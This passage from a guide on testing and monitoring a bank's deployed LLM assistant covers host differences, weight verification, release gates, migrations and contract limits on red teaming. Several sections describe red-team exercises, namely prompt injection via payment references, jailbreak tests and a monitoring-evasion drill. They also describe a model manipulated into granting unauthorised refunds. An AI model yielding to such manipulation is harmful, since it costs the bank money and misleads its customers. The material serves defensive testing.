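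The bank also has good reasons to keep its data away from the vendor. Every additional company that holds customers' transactions is another place the data could leak. Firms told Anthropic that adding such a company can mean notifying all their customers and changing contracts, and that in regulated industries only staff with the right clearance may see certain information. The vendor can also change its retention terms after the firm has built its product. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* notes that Anthropic's June rule overrode earlier zero-retention agreements.

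For an assistant that answers questions about fees, the bank will probably lose little if it keeps its data from the vendor and does the monitoring properly. It would lose more with an agent that writes and runs software, because an attacker could use such an agent against other companies, and the vendor has seen far more attacks of that kind than the bank has.

To replace the vendor's monitoring, the bank has to store conversations long enough to compare them, search for near-identical messages across accounts, and count how often its tools reject a request. It should then test whether this works. For example, a red team could send 200 versions of one attack from 50 fake customer accounts over a week, without telling the monitoring staff. If nobody notices, the monitoring would probably miss a real attack of the same kind. If someone notices on the fifth day, the bank knows roughly how many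 attempts an attacker gets. The test has to run where the monitoring runs, so the bank should mark the fake accounts in a way the monitoring staff cannot see and make sure those accounts cannot move real money.

A host with less access to a customer's data can still restrict the customer's service. Microsoft may still run automatic checks on a customer that has opted out of storage and human review, and may restrict the customer's access if it finds signs of severe or repeated abuse. AWS emails questions about suspected violations to the address on the customer's account and can suspend access if nobody replies. If that address belongs to an engineer who has left the company, an attacker's misuse of the assistant could lead to an outage for all its users.

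### When the bank holds the weights

When the bank has its own copy of the weights, it decides when anything changes. Nobody else can point the model's name to a different model, retire the model with three months' notice or replace the serving software overnight. The bank can run September's test on the same files and software it used in March. If the results differ by more than chance would explain, the cause must be on the bank's side, for example in its documents, hardware or prompt, all of which it can inspect. Customers' conversations also do not have to leave the bank's systems.

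But the model also stops receiving improvements automatically. When OpenAI trained the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas to resist newly discovered attacks, all its users received the new version without doing anything. A bank that hosts its own copy of the weights has to learn that a fix exists, download it, test it and install it. If this takes three weeks, an attack published on the first day keeps working for three weeks. There may also be no fix, because the vendor now improves only a newer model. The serving software needs security updates as well, and each update can slightly change the model's answers.

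The bank can shorten the delay by following the vendor's security announcements, keeping a spare server for testing, and deciding in advance who may approve an urgent update. Until it has tested the new version, it can change its code to limit the harm, for instance by lowering the refund limit from £200 to £20.

The safeguards around a vendor's service may be missing too. A firm that downloads an open-weight model does not get the classifiers that the vendor runs around its hosted models, the staff who investigate alerts, or the automated attackers that look for new weaknesses. Open models can receive less monitoring even on a shared cloud. On Bedrock, AWS keeps suspicious traffic to OpenAI's closed models for up to 30 days to look for misuse, but this rule does not cover OpenAI's open-weight models, such as `gpt-oss-120b`.

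The bank can build a replacement filter. OpenAI publishes open-weight models called `gpt-oss-safeguard`, which classify text according to a policy the user writes, and the bank could run one on its own machines. A filter written for a bank could work better than a general one because it could look for account numbers and refund fraud. But the bank would then have another model to test. If the filter blocked 0.5% of legitimate conversations, about 50 customers a day would get no answer.

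Control of the weights is most valuable to a firm that needs stable answers and has the staff to maintain the system. A small firm with one engineer would probably be safer on a managed service, even though the vendor can change the model. The firm could rerun its tests after a change, but if it hosted the model itself, it might never learn about an attack because nobody else would be monitoring the system.

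### Different hosts, different results

In August 2026, Abraham and Bucknall documented several differences between hosts that make it unsafe for a firm to rely on tests run on the vendor's API when it uses the same model on a private cloud.

A cloud host can keep offering a model after the vendor has retired it from its own API. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its API on 20 April 2026, but Bedrock listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. The gap was even longer for a Cohere model, which left the vendor's API in September 2025 and stayed on Bedrock until August 2026. A firm that learned of a retirement at short notice could gain time by moving to another host. But it would have to test the model there first, and it could not count on the vendor to keep publishing evidence about a model it had retired.

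Azure also has default filters that OpenAI's own API does not. They block prompts and answers containing hate, violence, sexual content or self-harm that Azure rates as medium severity or worse. Other Microsoft checks look for jailbreaks in users' messages and for copyrighted text and code in the model's answers. Tests on OpenAI's API could not reveal the effects of these filters. Suppose a customer in debt tells the bank's assistant that she has thought about hurting herself. On OpenAI's API, the model might answer with sympathy and a helpline number. On Azure, the filter might block her message and return an error, and what she sees would then depend on the bank's app.

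The default filters can also miss things the bank cares about. Microsoft's list of default filters for text models includes jailbreaks in the user's message but not instructions hidden in documents or other material, so the bank should not expect the defaults to stop an attack in a payment reference. Microsoft trained and tested the four main filters in eight languages, including English, German and Chinese, and warns that quality may vary in others. A bank with many Polish-speaking customers should test them in Polish. Customers can change the filters, but administrators can set a minimum level, which prevents a team from running a deployment with weaker protection than the bank tested.

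Numerical precision is harder to check. Together AI states that it serves OpenAI's `gpt-oss-120b` in MXFP4, the four-bit format in which OpenAI released the model. Abraham and Bucknall found that Groq serves the same weights but does not disclose the precision. A firm that moves between the two hosts therefore cannot tell from their documentation whether the precision has changed, though lower precision does not always make answers noticeably worse.

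Faults can also differ between hosts. Anthropic's routing bug in 2025 affected a much larger share of requests on its own API than on Bedrock. A test result therefore applies only to the host where the test ran. If the bank keeps a second host in reserve for outages, it has to run its tests there too, or it will be using an untested system when its staff are busiest.

After the move, the bank can concentrate on repeating its tests of answers, filters and attacks, because those results depend on the host. It needs only one run of the tests that send requests straight to its own refund tool, to confirm that the connection works. Some hosts restrict comparisons with other hosts. Together AI's terms, for example, prohibit "competitive analysis or benchmarking", so the bank should ask for permission before it compares hosts.

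### How to check what a host serves

#### File hashes

If the bank holds the weights, it can check each file by its hash, or fingerprint. Changing a single digit in the file changes the hash. When the bank downloads a model, it computes the hash of each file and compares it with the one the vendor published. It repeats the check each time a server loads the model. If the hashes match, the files are almost certainly identical.

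The bank should also record hashes for everything else that affects the answers, such as the serving software, its configuration, the files that split text into tokens and the template that marks which words came from the customer. If an engineer converts the weights to a lower precision, the files and their hashes change, and the bank should treat the result as a new model.

A matching hash shows that the bank has the file the vendor published, but not that the file is safe. Microsoft points out that malware can be hidden inside an AI model. The bank should therefore scan the files before loading them and run the model on a machine that can reach only the systems it needs.

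Among hosted services, Replicate's content hashes come closest to this. Replicate also keeps old versions available, so six months after a test, a customer can still request the exact version in its test record. The customer still has to trust Replicate to run that version, which isn't necessary when the customer computes the hash from its own file.

#### Hardware attestation

*Hardware attestation* is a way for a customer to check what a remote computer is running without relying only on the host's word. It uses chips that can encrypt a program's memory, so that even the people who run the server cannot easily read or change it. In outline, it works like this:

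1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip and publishes the information needed to verify its signatures.
2. When the server starts, the chip computes a hash of the software it loads.
3. The customer sends a random number, and the chip signs a report that contains this number and the hash. The random number prevents the host from sending an old report.
4. The customer checks the signature and compares the hash with the one it expects.

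If everything matches, the customer has good evidence that a genuine chip loaded that exact software. This may not prove anything about the model, because the hash may cover only the serving program, which could then load any weights the host gives it. To rule this out, the program must check the hash of the weights before loading them. The customer must also connect directly to that program. Otherwise, the host could show a report from one server and send the requests to another.

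Even a perfect attestation report does not show that the model gives good answers, and it doesn't cover a filter on a different server unless that server provides its own report. For a closed model, the vendor would also have to publish the hash of the version it tested, and Abraham and Bucknall found no vendor that lets outsiders confirm that the served model is the tested one. Attestation is most useful today to a firm that runs its own weights on rented machines, because the firm knows which hash to expect and can check that the cloud provider has not changed the software. The firm still has to trust the chip's manufacturer and assume that nobody has extracted the chip's secret key.

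#### Comparison with reference weights

If the host offers neither hashes nor attestation but the weights are public, the bank can run the model itself and compare answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025) developed a statistical test for this in *Model Equality Testing*. The tester sends the same prompts, with the same settings, to the host and to a reference copy of the model, and collects about ten answers per prompt from each. Because individual answers vary by chance, the test compares how closely the host's answers resemble the reference answers with how closely the answers from each source resemble one another.

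To measure resemblance, a program compares two answers to the same prompt character by character and records how often they have the same character in the same position. It calculates three averages. *A* is the similarity between two answers from the host, *B* is the similarity between two reference answers, and *C* is the similarity between one answer from each. The difference between the two sources is then:

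*D* = *A* + *B* − 2*C*

If the host serves the same model, all three averages should be about equal and *D* should be close to zero. Suppose *A* is 0.62, *B* is 0.60 and *C* is 0.55. Then *D* is 0.62 + 0.60 − 2 × 0.55 = 0.12. A permutation test, like the one for log probabilities in the previous section, shows whether chance could easily produce a value that large. Statisticians call this kind of measure the *maximum mean discrepancy*.

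Gao and colleagues first tested the method on models they had deliberately altered, for instance by quantizing them. Its median power was 77.4%, so it would miss a typical alteration in about one in four tests. In the summer of 2024, they used it on commercial services offering four of Meta's Llama models. Of 31 endpoints, 11 (35%) gave answers that differed significantly from those of the weights Meta had released.

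That result means that in about a third of cases, customers who asked for a model by name received something measurably different from what the name suggested. The 11 hosts did not necessarily cheat their customers. A host might have quantized the model, added a watermark or made a mistake in its settings, and some of these changes may hardly affect the quality of the answers. The result is also more than two years old, so it is not an estimate of the share of hosts that differ today.

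In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) studied hosts that secretly replace a model with a cheaper one, sometimes for only some requests, and try to avoid detection. They found that tests based only on text have trouble detecting subtle replacements and hosts that adapt to the test. Log probabilities provide stronger evidence where a host returns them. The paper also discusses hardware attestation as a possible solution, though hosts would have to adopt it and accept somewhat slower performance.

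Vendors have an interest in these checks too, because customers may blame them for a host's mistakes. In 2025, the Chinese vendor Moonshot published a tool that checks how well other companies serve its Kimi K2 model. It sends each host the same tool-use requests and compares the results with those from Moonshot's own service, checking whether the model calls a tool when it should and whether the call follows the required format. This is closer to what the bank needs than a comparison of characters. If a host's version of the model sometimes writes the refund amount in the wrong field, those refunds fail, even if its ordinary answers are indistinguishable from the original's.

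The bank has no reference weights for a closed model such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude, but it can compare the private-cloud version with the vendor's own API, provided it uses only invented customer data. If the two differ, the bank still does not know which one matches the model the vendor tested, because both could have changed. The comparison is mainly useful for showing when results from one service should not be relied on for the other.

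### Moving the bank's assistant to its own machines

Suppose the bank uses OpenAI's API and decides to host a model itself instead. OpenAI does not release the weights of its flagship models, so the bank has to switch to an open-weight model at the same time. If the assistant gets worse, the new model or the new servers could be the cause.

To tell these apart, the bank can test a third system in between. It runs its 500 questions on the old assistant, then on the new model in the setup its vendor recommends, and finally on the new model as the bank's own servers will run it, with the weights compressed to fit fewer chips. The results might look like this:

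| System | Correct answers out of 500 |
|---|---|
| Old model on OpenAI's API | 480 |
| New model in the recommended setup | 471 |
| New model on the bank's servers | 452 |

The assistant has lost 28 correct answers, nine when the model changed and 19 when the bank moved it to its own servers. The loss of nine could easily be chance, so the bank should compare the systems question by question, as the section on statistics explains. It makes more sense to investigate the loss of 19 first. If using the original weights on the bank's servers restores most of those answers, the bank would do better to buy more memory than to look for another model.

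Because the model is new, the bank has to rerun all its behaviour tests, including the fee questions, the pairs that differ only in the customer's name, the requests that closely resemble forbidden ones, and the attacks through payment references. For the reasons given in earlier sections, testers also need to develop new attacks against the model, and staff need to label a sample of its answers to check the grader again.

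The engineers may need to rewrite the system prompt for the new model. They should do this before the final comparison and without looking at the hidden test set. Otherwise the bank might reject a good model because it was tested with a prompt written for another one.

The move also calls for tests that the bank did not need before:

- **Files.** Before each start, a program compares the hashes of the weights, the software and the configuration with the approved list. To test the check itself, an engineer changes one character in a configuration file and confirms that the server refuses to start.
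- **Filters.** The bank sends messages that its new filters should block, legitimate messages that they should let through, and a few in every language its customers commonly use.
- **Busy periods.** The bank repeats part of its test while simulated customers send as many requests as on its busiest day. Besides the effects of batch size described earlier, an overloaded server may cut answers short.
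- **Long conversations.** A server with too little memory may have to limit how much text the model can read. The tester puts an important fact at the start of a long conversation and asks about it at the end.
- **Monitoring.** A red team carries out the 200-attempt exercise described above, since the vendor is no longer there to notice a real one.
- **Urgent fixes.** Staff install a harmless update as if it repaired a serious weakness, measure how long the whole process takes, and then practise returning to the previous version.

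Red Hat, which sells software for running models, recommends that regulated firms keep results from three kinds of test before deployment: red teaming, exposure of personal data, and toxic output. The bank's disclosure tests already cover personal data, but the bank may never have tested for toxic output because it relied on the vendor's training and filters. It should now check whether the assistant stays polite when a customer insults it or asks it to insult someone else.

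Finally, the bank can send copies of some real questions to the new assistant for a few weeks while customers still receive answers from the old one. The bank must simulate the refund tool for the new assistant, or it could pay a refund twice. Staff then compare the two assistants' answers, starting with the cases where only one requested a refund. The comparison also gives the bank a record of normal results on its own machines, which it will need to judge the first update.

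## Setting the schedule and acting on results

The bank now has probes, a regression set, attack tests and the statistics to interpret their results. It still has to decide how often to run each test, which results should block a change, and what its staff should do when something fails.

### Events and intervals

Some tests should follow an event, such as a new prompt, because the bank knows that something has changed. Others should run at fixed intervals, because vendors, customers and attackers can all change without telling the bank. A reasonable schedule for the bank's assistant might look like this:

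| Test | Interval | Also run after |
|---|---|---|
| Change probe | Every hour | – |
| Short regression set of 100 cases | Every day | – |
| Full test set | Every week | Any change to the model, prompt, documents, tools or filters, and any alarm from the probe |
| Human red teaming | Every three months | A new model, a new tool or a new source of text |

This schedule is only an example. The bank should test more often if it uses an alias instead of a snapshot, or if it lets the assistant make larger payments. It could test less often if it ran fixed weights on its own machines, or if staff read every answer before a customer saw it.

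Published schedules differ widely. As a rule of thumb, Badagi and colleagues recommend testing every prompt at least daily and after any model or prompt change, and investigating if a score falls by more than 5% in a week. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) reports that developers at Meta ran one 519-question test of a data-analysis agent 574 times in 52 days, or about 11 times a day. The recruitment firm micro1 has people score recordings of its AI job interviewer about once every two weeks.

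The micro1 data show why a firm should not test only after its own releases. *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) analysed 2,611 scored interviews from March to August 2026. The largest jump in the interviewer's average score came in late May, seven weeks after the last release, and nothing in the firm's change log explains it. The vendor may have changed the model, someone may have changed a setting outside the log, or different people may have been applying for jobs. This jump was an improvement, but a decline could also have occurred without an explanation in the log.

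Zhang and Esposito estimate that if micro1 stopped testing, its uncertainty about the interviewer would take about five weeks to grow as large as the effect of its biggest release. The estimate is imprecise because it depends on a few sudden jumps in one product, so the bank should not adopt five weeks as its own limit.

### What testing costs and what delay costs

Suppose the vendor charges $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. A run of 1,140 tests, enough to detect most rises in wrong answers from 2% to 4%, might use 2,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens per test:

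2.28 million × $4 + 0.57 million × $20 = $9.12 + $11.40 = $20.52

Running the tests weekly would cost about $1,070 a year before grading and staff. Tests that use tools cost more, because the software sends the conversation to the model again after each tool call. Staff time costs even more. If someone paid $40 an hour reads 100 of the answers at two minutes each, that adds $133 and brings the total to about $150 per run.

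Suppose wrong answers rise from 2% to 4% just after a weekly run. With 10,000 conversations a day, customers receive about 1,400 extra wrong answers before the next run. That run has an 80% chance of detecting the rise. If it misses the rise, the fault continues for at least another week. Slow grading adds to the delay. At micro1, reviewers often signed off a score about a week after the interview. If the bank's graders took that long, the total would double to about 2,800.

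Running the full set daily instead of weekly would cost about $6,400 more a year in tokens. If the error rate doubled twice a year, on random days, the average wait between a doubling and the next run would fall from three and a half days to half a day. This would prevent about 600 wrong answers each time, or 1,200 a year, at just over $5 each. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much a wrong answer costs the bank. The calculation also excludes the cost of having staff read the results every day.

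Zhang and Esposito give a formula for this trade-off. Let *c* be the cost of a run and *h* the number of weeks between runs, so that testing costs *c*/*h* a week. Let *K* be the amount by which the expected weekly loss grows with each week since the last run. On average, the bank is halfway between runs, so out-of-date results cost it *Kh*/2 a week. The total is lowest when:

*h* = √(2*c* / *K*)

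If a run costs $150 and *K* is $300, the best interval is one week. If the bank lets the assistant make larger refunds and *K* rises to $1,200, the best interval falls to half a week. The formula assumes that each run measures the assistant fairly precisely. Zhang and Esposito could not calculate micro1's best interval because they did not know its costs. The bank can only guess *K* at first, but the formula is useful even with a rough guess. Because it uses a square root, a guess four times too high makes the interval only half as long as it should be.

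The short daily set costs less than $2 a run and catches large faults sooner. It cannot distinguish an error rate of 2% from 4%, because the expected counts of two and four failures are too close to tell apart. But if a new filter started blocking half of all refund requests, the bank would see it the same day.

She and Lin tested ways to choose a smaller set of test questions. Meta deployed one that sorts the questions by difficulty, using past results, divides them into equal groups and takes the middle question from each. With 100 of the 519 questions, the estimated pass rate differed from the full test's by 2.7 percentage points on average, compared with 2.9 for a random choice. With 200 questions, the figures were 1.4 and 1.8. Choosing each question based on the previous answers was more accurate but harder to run, because the software could no longer send all the questions at once.

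In the study, reusing old results for questions that nearly always passed or nearly always failed was less accurate for the same number of questions. It also suits regression testing badly, because a new fault would show up as a failure on a question that has always passed. The study did not measure how often a short set misses a regression or leads to a different release decision, so the bank should use the full set when deciding whether to release a change.

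### Release gates

A *release gate* blocks a change from going live if its test results don't meet criteria fixed in advance. GitHub's *How to evaluate LLMs before production* describes a gate for a system that filters false alarms from a scanner for leaked passwords and keys. Because a system could eliminate false alarms by dismissing every alarm, GitHub limited how far *recall*, the share of real secrets the system still catches, could fall. It chose the version that removed the most false alarms within that limit while also meeting requirements for speed and cost. On GitHub's test data, the system removed 95% of false alarms. GitHub does not publish the recall limit, so outsiders cannot judge how strict it was.

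Severe failures need their own limit because the average score can improve while they become more common. After micro1's release of 12 April, the interviewer's average score rose by 0.20 standard deviations, but critical failures, such as lost data or badly unsynchronised sound, rose by 4.7 percentage points. Zhang and Esposito cannot tell whether the release or a fault in the recording system caused the increase in failures. In either case, a check based only on the average score would have approved the release.

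Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, found a similar pattern when comparing three OpenAI models. They asked each model 900 public benchmark questions, 50 times each. They counted a question as reliably worse if the chance of a correct answer fell by at least 20 percentage points and the fall remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of questions tested. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the average score on hard mathematics rose by 7.3 points, but 6% of the questions became reliably worse. Xu and Wu deliberately chose benchmarks on which the models often gave inconsistent answers, so answers to a bank's routine questions would probably change less.

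The instruction-following score fell by 3.9 points from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol under strict grading, but hardly fell when the grader ignored small formatting differences. Such differences can break the refund tool, so the bank's gate should check tool calls strictly.

The bank might set these limits:

| Measure | Condition for release |
|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 95% confidence that the rate has risen by less than one percentage point |
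| Unauthorised refunds | 95% confidence that the assistant grants fewer than 1% of the requests it should refuse |
| Legitimate refunds | The assistant grants at least 94% of them |
| Disclosure of another customer's data | None in any test |

If the bank tests 1,000 independent refund requests that the assistant should refuse, it needs four or fewer wrongly granted refunds to have the required confidence that the true rate is below 1%. With 16 or more, it can be equally confident that the rate is above 1%. Between five and 15, the result is inconclusive, so the gate needs a rule for that range. The bank could allow one further run with 2,000 new requests and block the change if that run doesn't pass either. A version with a true rate of exactly 1% would pass the first run about 3% of the time, but a second run would raise its overall chance of passing to between 6% and 7%. The bank should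 not allow a third run, because that would raise the chance further.

*When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software company Verint dealt with uncertain results when it had to replace Claude 3 Haiku. Verint's system answers questions for call-centre staff and handles 5.3 million chats a month. The company first removed two candidate models that could not reliably produce the required output format. It then compared the remaining candidates with Claude 3 Haiku and counted "I don't know" separately from wrong answers, because it considered a wrong answer worse.

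Verint's written rule removed only models that were measurably less accurate or slower, or that returned "I don't know" much more often. In practice, Verint also dropped two models whose results were too uncertain to show an improvement. It could be this strict because it had other candidates. A bank with only one possible replacement would need another option, such as launching the new model with fewer tools.

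A gate can also be too lenient. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) reports that an automatic gate approved 36 of 38 runs over four weeks, and that no approved version later failed it. This is weak evidence that the versions were good, because the same gate tested them each time. The bank can check its own gate by submitting a deliberately damaged version, such as one with last year's fee schedule, and confirming that the gate blocks it.

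### Copied traffic, gradual rollout and rollback

A version that passes the gate may still fail on questions the tests left out. The bank can look for these failures by running the new version on copies of real messages, as in the move to its own machines. Conffab's *How Canva built an Agentic Support Experience using Langfuse Observability* describes this practice at Canva, a design-software company that collects about 10,000 records a day this way. Copying all of the bank's traffic would cost about $180 a day at the token prices above. tianpan.co's *Releasing AI Features Without Breaking Production* (2026), a blog post, recommends copying traffic only for major changes because it roughly doubles spending on the model. To spend less, the bank could also copy only one conversation in ten.

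Copied traffic works best for testing the first reply in a conversation. After that, the customer is responding to the old assistant, so her next message may not make sense as a response to the new one. To test whole conversations, the bank has to let some customers use the new version.

In a gradual rollout, the bank might move 1% of customers to the new version, then 10%, then half, then all. It should assign each customer, rather than each conversation, to a version so that nobody switches between versions from one day to the next. Before each increase, staff check the same limits as in the gate. But the bank learns little about rare failures from the early steps. If it receives 200 refund requests a day that it should refuse, the 1% step includes about two of them a day. The bank should therefore require staff approval before paying any refund from the new version until it has enough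 cases to judge that version.

Results from a trial may not hold after the full rollout. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) reports that a customer-support agent made at least one consultation error in 9.3% of the interactions that experts assessed in a trial, compared with 25.9% for the control. After deployment, experts found errors in 12.1% of the consultations they reviewed. The higher rate doesn't show that the agent got worse, because the customers and the samples may have differed, but it is a reason for the bank to keep grading a sample after the last customer has moved.

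The bank should save the model name, prompt, documents, tools, filters and settings as one package so that it can quickly restore the old version if the new one fails during the rollout. If engineers restored only the old model and left the new prompt in place, customers would get a combination that nobody had tested. Restoring the package does not recover any refunds the new version has already paid.

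Rollback stops working once the vendor retires the old model, because requests for it then fail. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) compared code changes in open-source projects with the retirement dates of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and estimated that 82% of the changes away from a retired model came after the shutdown date. Reviewers judged that about 40% of these late changes repaired a failure in production, while most of the rest were planned changes that mentioned no failure. Firms with paid support staff probably do better than open-source projects, but the study shows that a published date alone is not enough to make people act in time.

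In about 8% of the genuine migrations, the software hid the error, for instance by showing an apology. One program that identified dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time. The bank can check for this in its test environment by requesting a model name that does not exist and confirming that the software alerts staff instead of returning a made-up reply.

The bank therefore needs a different fallback before the shutdown date. This could be another model that has passed the gate, or the new model without its refund tool.

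### After a failure

Suppose the weekly run shows that the assistant has started to promise refunds it should refuse. The bank's staff could work through these steps:

1. **Reproduce.** They run the failed cases 20 times each and read the answers. They also rerun the grader on old answers, in case it has changed. At micro1, a stricter reviewer joined in May, and the average score stayed flat although the interviewer was improving.
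2. **Isolate.** They restore last week's prompt, documents, tools and filters one at a time and rerun the cases after each step. If none of these explains the failure, they check the probe's record and compare the model with the same one on another host.
3. **Contain.** They remove the refund tool or have staff approve each refund. With 300 refund requests a day at two minutes each, approval takes ten hours of staff time.
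4. **Report.** They send the vendor or host the failed requests with any customer data removed, along with the times, region, exact model name and request identifiers. The bank may also have legal reporting duties.
5. **Fix.** They change the faulty part, or work around it if it belongs to the vendor.
6. **Retest.** They run the full set, because a stricter refund instruction may also make the assistant refuse legitimate refunds.
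7. **Record.** They write down the cause, how long it lasted and who was affected, and add the case to the regression set.

If a failure is already costing money or exposing data, staff should contain it before looking for the cause. They can remove a tool in minutes, whereas finding the cause may take days.

Badagi and colleagues add a check to the last step. Before the bank deploys the fix, it should run the new test on the faulty version and confirm that the test fails. Otherwise, the test might pass whether or not the fault is present. They also recommend asking why the existing tests missed the problem. The reason might be a missing case, a vague instruction to the grader or a type of attack that nobody had tried.

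### Why the model and the prompt should change separately

If the bank changes the model and the prompt together and refunds go wrong, it won't know which one to fix. One change can also hide the other's effect. Suppose a new model grants 14 more unauthorised refunds in the test and a new prompt prevents 14. The total stays the same, and an engineer who later shortens the prompt brings the problem back without knowing why. The micro1 release in April changed the voice model, the speech software and the prompt at once, so even a clear rise in failures would not have shown which change to reverse.

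Badagi and colleagues recommend testing the new model with the old prompt first, and changing the prompt only once those results are stable. GitHub also tests model and prompt changes separately before combining them.

The first test only provides a starting point, so it does little harm if the old prompt suits the new model badly. The old prompt may also work better than expected. For one of its candidate models, Verint tried two prompts revised by hand, two from an open-source optimiser and one from an Amazon tool. None was clearly better overall than its original prompt, written for Claude 3 Haiku, and the Amazon version was less accurate on one of the two test sets.

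### A forced upgrade

Suppose the vendor announces that it will retire the bank's snapshot in three months. In the first week, the bank tests the recommended successor with the old prompt, using the limits it has already set. It gets the results in the first two columns:

| | Old model | New model, old prompt | New model, stricter prompt | New model, old prompt, new refund rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
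| Wrong answers in 3,000 questions | 60 | 36 | 38 | 36 |
| Unauthorised refunds in 1,000 requests | 4 | 18 | 3 | 6 |
| Refunds granted in 500 legitimate requests | 480 | 484 | 440 | 478 |
| Disclosures | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Result | – | Blocked | Blocked | Inconclusive, then passed |

The new model would give about 80 fewer wrong answers a day. With 200 requests a day that it should refuse, it would also grant about three more unauthorised refunds, and a £20 limit in the refund tool would keep the extra loss below £60 a day. That might be a reasonable exchange if the number of such requests stayed at 200, but it would probably rise. More customers would try a particular story once they learned that it worked, and the daily loss would grow. The bank therefore set a separate limit for unauthorised refunds, so that better answers elsewhere could not offset them.

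Staff read the 18 failures and find that in 13 of them, the customer claimed that someone at the bank had promised her a refund, and the new model issued it without checking her record. Engineers first add a prompt instruction to treat such claims sceptically. Unauthorised refunds fall to three, but the assistant now refuses 60 of the 500 legitimate requests, so the gate blocks this version too.

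The engineers then restore the old prompt and change the refund tool so that it accepts a promise as a reason for a refund only if the customer's record contains a note of it. Because they have seen the earlier cases, the bank tests this version on new ones. The test finds six unauthorised refunds in 1,000 cases, which is inconclusive, so the bank uses its one further run and finds eight in 2,000, which passes. The new rule would also have made the old model safer.

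The bank can plan the 13 weeks like this:

| Weeks | Work |
|---|---|
| 1 | Test the new model with the old prompt |
| 2–4 | Find the causes of failures and try one fix at a time |
| 5 | Run the final tests and human red teaming, and check the grader on the new model's answers |
| 6–7 | Compare the versions on copied traffic |
| 8–10 | Move customers over gradually |
| 11–13 | Keep the old model ready for a rollback |

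This is not much time if the bank has never done a migration before. *Prompt Migration* (2025) reports that the first migration at the software company Tursio took a couple of months and later ones took a couple of weeks. At Verint, each product goes through a migration about once a year, so the bank should keep its scripts and notes for the next one.

The bank also decides in advance that if no version has passed by the end of week seven, it will launch the new model without the refund tool and have staff handle refunds. That way, nobody is under pressure to relax the refund limit as the shutdown approaches. The bank could do this in week two and give customers the better answers sooner, but it would need ten hours of staff time a day. Those staff are already busy with card fraud, so the bank keeps the old model for the extra weeks. After week 13, the version without the refund tool becomes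 its fallback.

### When a light version is enough

Continuous testing can cost more than the errors it prevents. Suppose the bank also uses a model to summarise internal meetings, 50 times a day. If its error rate doubled from 2% to 4%, staff would get about seven extra bad summaries a week. A weekly run at $150 would cost more than $20 for each extra bad summary, even if this increase happened every week and the test always caught it. The people who attended the meeting would notice most of the mistakes anyway.

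There is also little direct evidence that continuous testing pays for itself. At micro1, support tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical issues, while measured interview quality improved. But the firm had no untested version for comparison, and Zhang and Esposito do not claim that testing caused the improvement. They also note that testing has no value if the firm cannot act on the results. A team without the staff to repair faults would do better to limit what its assistant can do than to pay for more tests.

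Bajaj divides uses into four classes to decide how much testing each needs, and sets a maximum number of failures per 1,000 requests for each class, with severe failures counting for more. The limits are one for decisions such as credit approval, five for customer service, 20 for internal tools and 100 for experiments. The classes are more useful than the numbers, which are largely one author's judgement. The bank's normal rate of 2% wrong answers is 20 per 1,000, which would exceed the customer-service limit even if every mistake were minor. Bajaj's example of a credit system also wrongly gives the system's failures as 50% of the limit, when the formula gives 5%.

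Lighter testing is reasonable where a person checks the output before anyone relies on it, mistakes are easy to correct, and the model cannot act through tools. Meeting summaries, first drafts and experiments with invented data usually qualify. For these uses, the bank could log the model names, run about 30 test cases after each change and once a month, and give users a simple way to report mistakes.

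Internal use alone does not qualify an assistant. One that reads outside emails and can send replies needs attack tests even if only five employees use it, because anyone who can email it can try to manipulate it. If someone later gives the meeting summariser permission to email its summaries to clients, the bank should run the full set of tests on it before that permission takes effect.

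## What contracts and regulation require

The bank's attack tests send the vendor's service thousands of prompts that look like misuse, so the bank has to know whether its contract allows such testing. The contract also determines how much the vendor must tell the bank about changes. Regulators impose further duties on firms, and more of them now expect firms to keep checking an AI system after launch.

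### Permission to test

OpenAI's Services Agreement forbids customers to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations". A jailbreak test attempts to do this, and the clause makes no exception for a customer's own red team. The agreement also forbids customers to circumvent rate limits, so a bank that spread a large attack test over several accounts to avoid a limit could breach both terms. A 2026 copy of the agreement from a reseller has the same wording and also restricts the development of competing models. OpenAI's *Business Terms* also require customers to follow the company's policies.

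OpenAI presumably does not object when customers attack their own applications, since it owns Promptfoo, which automates such attacks. But the bank should not rely on that, because OpenAI could enforce the clause at any time.

Anthropic's Commercial Terms, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, forbid customers from building a competing product, reverse engineering or duplicating the service, or helping anyone else do so. The bank's fee questions and refund tests do none of these things. Anthropic's *K12 Terms*, which apply to schools, make the customer responsible for evaluating whether the model's outputs suit its use, which it can hardly do without testing. Anthropic's usage policy has also required prior authorisation for jailbreaks and prompt injections that try to produce harmful output, so the bank should ask before it runs those.

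xAI has a customer agreement with a much broader ban. It prohibits any tools used to "probe, scan or attempt to penetrate or benchmark" its services. Read literally, this covers the bank's weekly regression run as well as its attacks, so a customer who intends to test continuously would need xAI to change the clause before signing.

Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to Claude in 2025, objecting that OpenAI's staff had used Anthropic's coding tools before the launch of GPT-5, but said it would keep OpenAI's access open for benchmarking and safety purposes (Gülen, 2025, *Anthropic bans OpenAI from using Claude for training*). That exception makes the decision less worrying for testers than it first appears.

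AWS's service terms permit benchmarks, but a customer who publishes the results must include everything others need to repeat them. AWS and Microsoft also let customers run penetration tests (simulated attacks on computer systems) against their own resources without asking first, although AWS limits this to certain services. Both prohibit tests that try to overload the service or reach another customer's data. The bank may therefore try to make its own assistant disclose Ben's balance to Asha, since it invented both customers. It may not try to make the shared service reveal another company's prompts, so it has to rely on the host's security audits for that risk.

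Even a test that the contract permits can trigger the host's misuse checks and lead to suspension. The excerpt of Anthropic's terms in ConductAtlas also allows suspension when a supplier withdraws something Anthropic needs to provide the service, and Anthropic accepts no liability for the customer's losses. The bank therefore needs its fallback even if it follows every rule.

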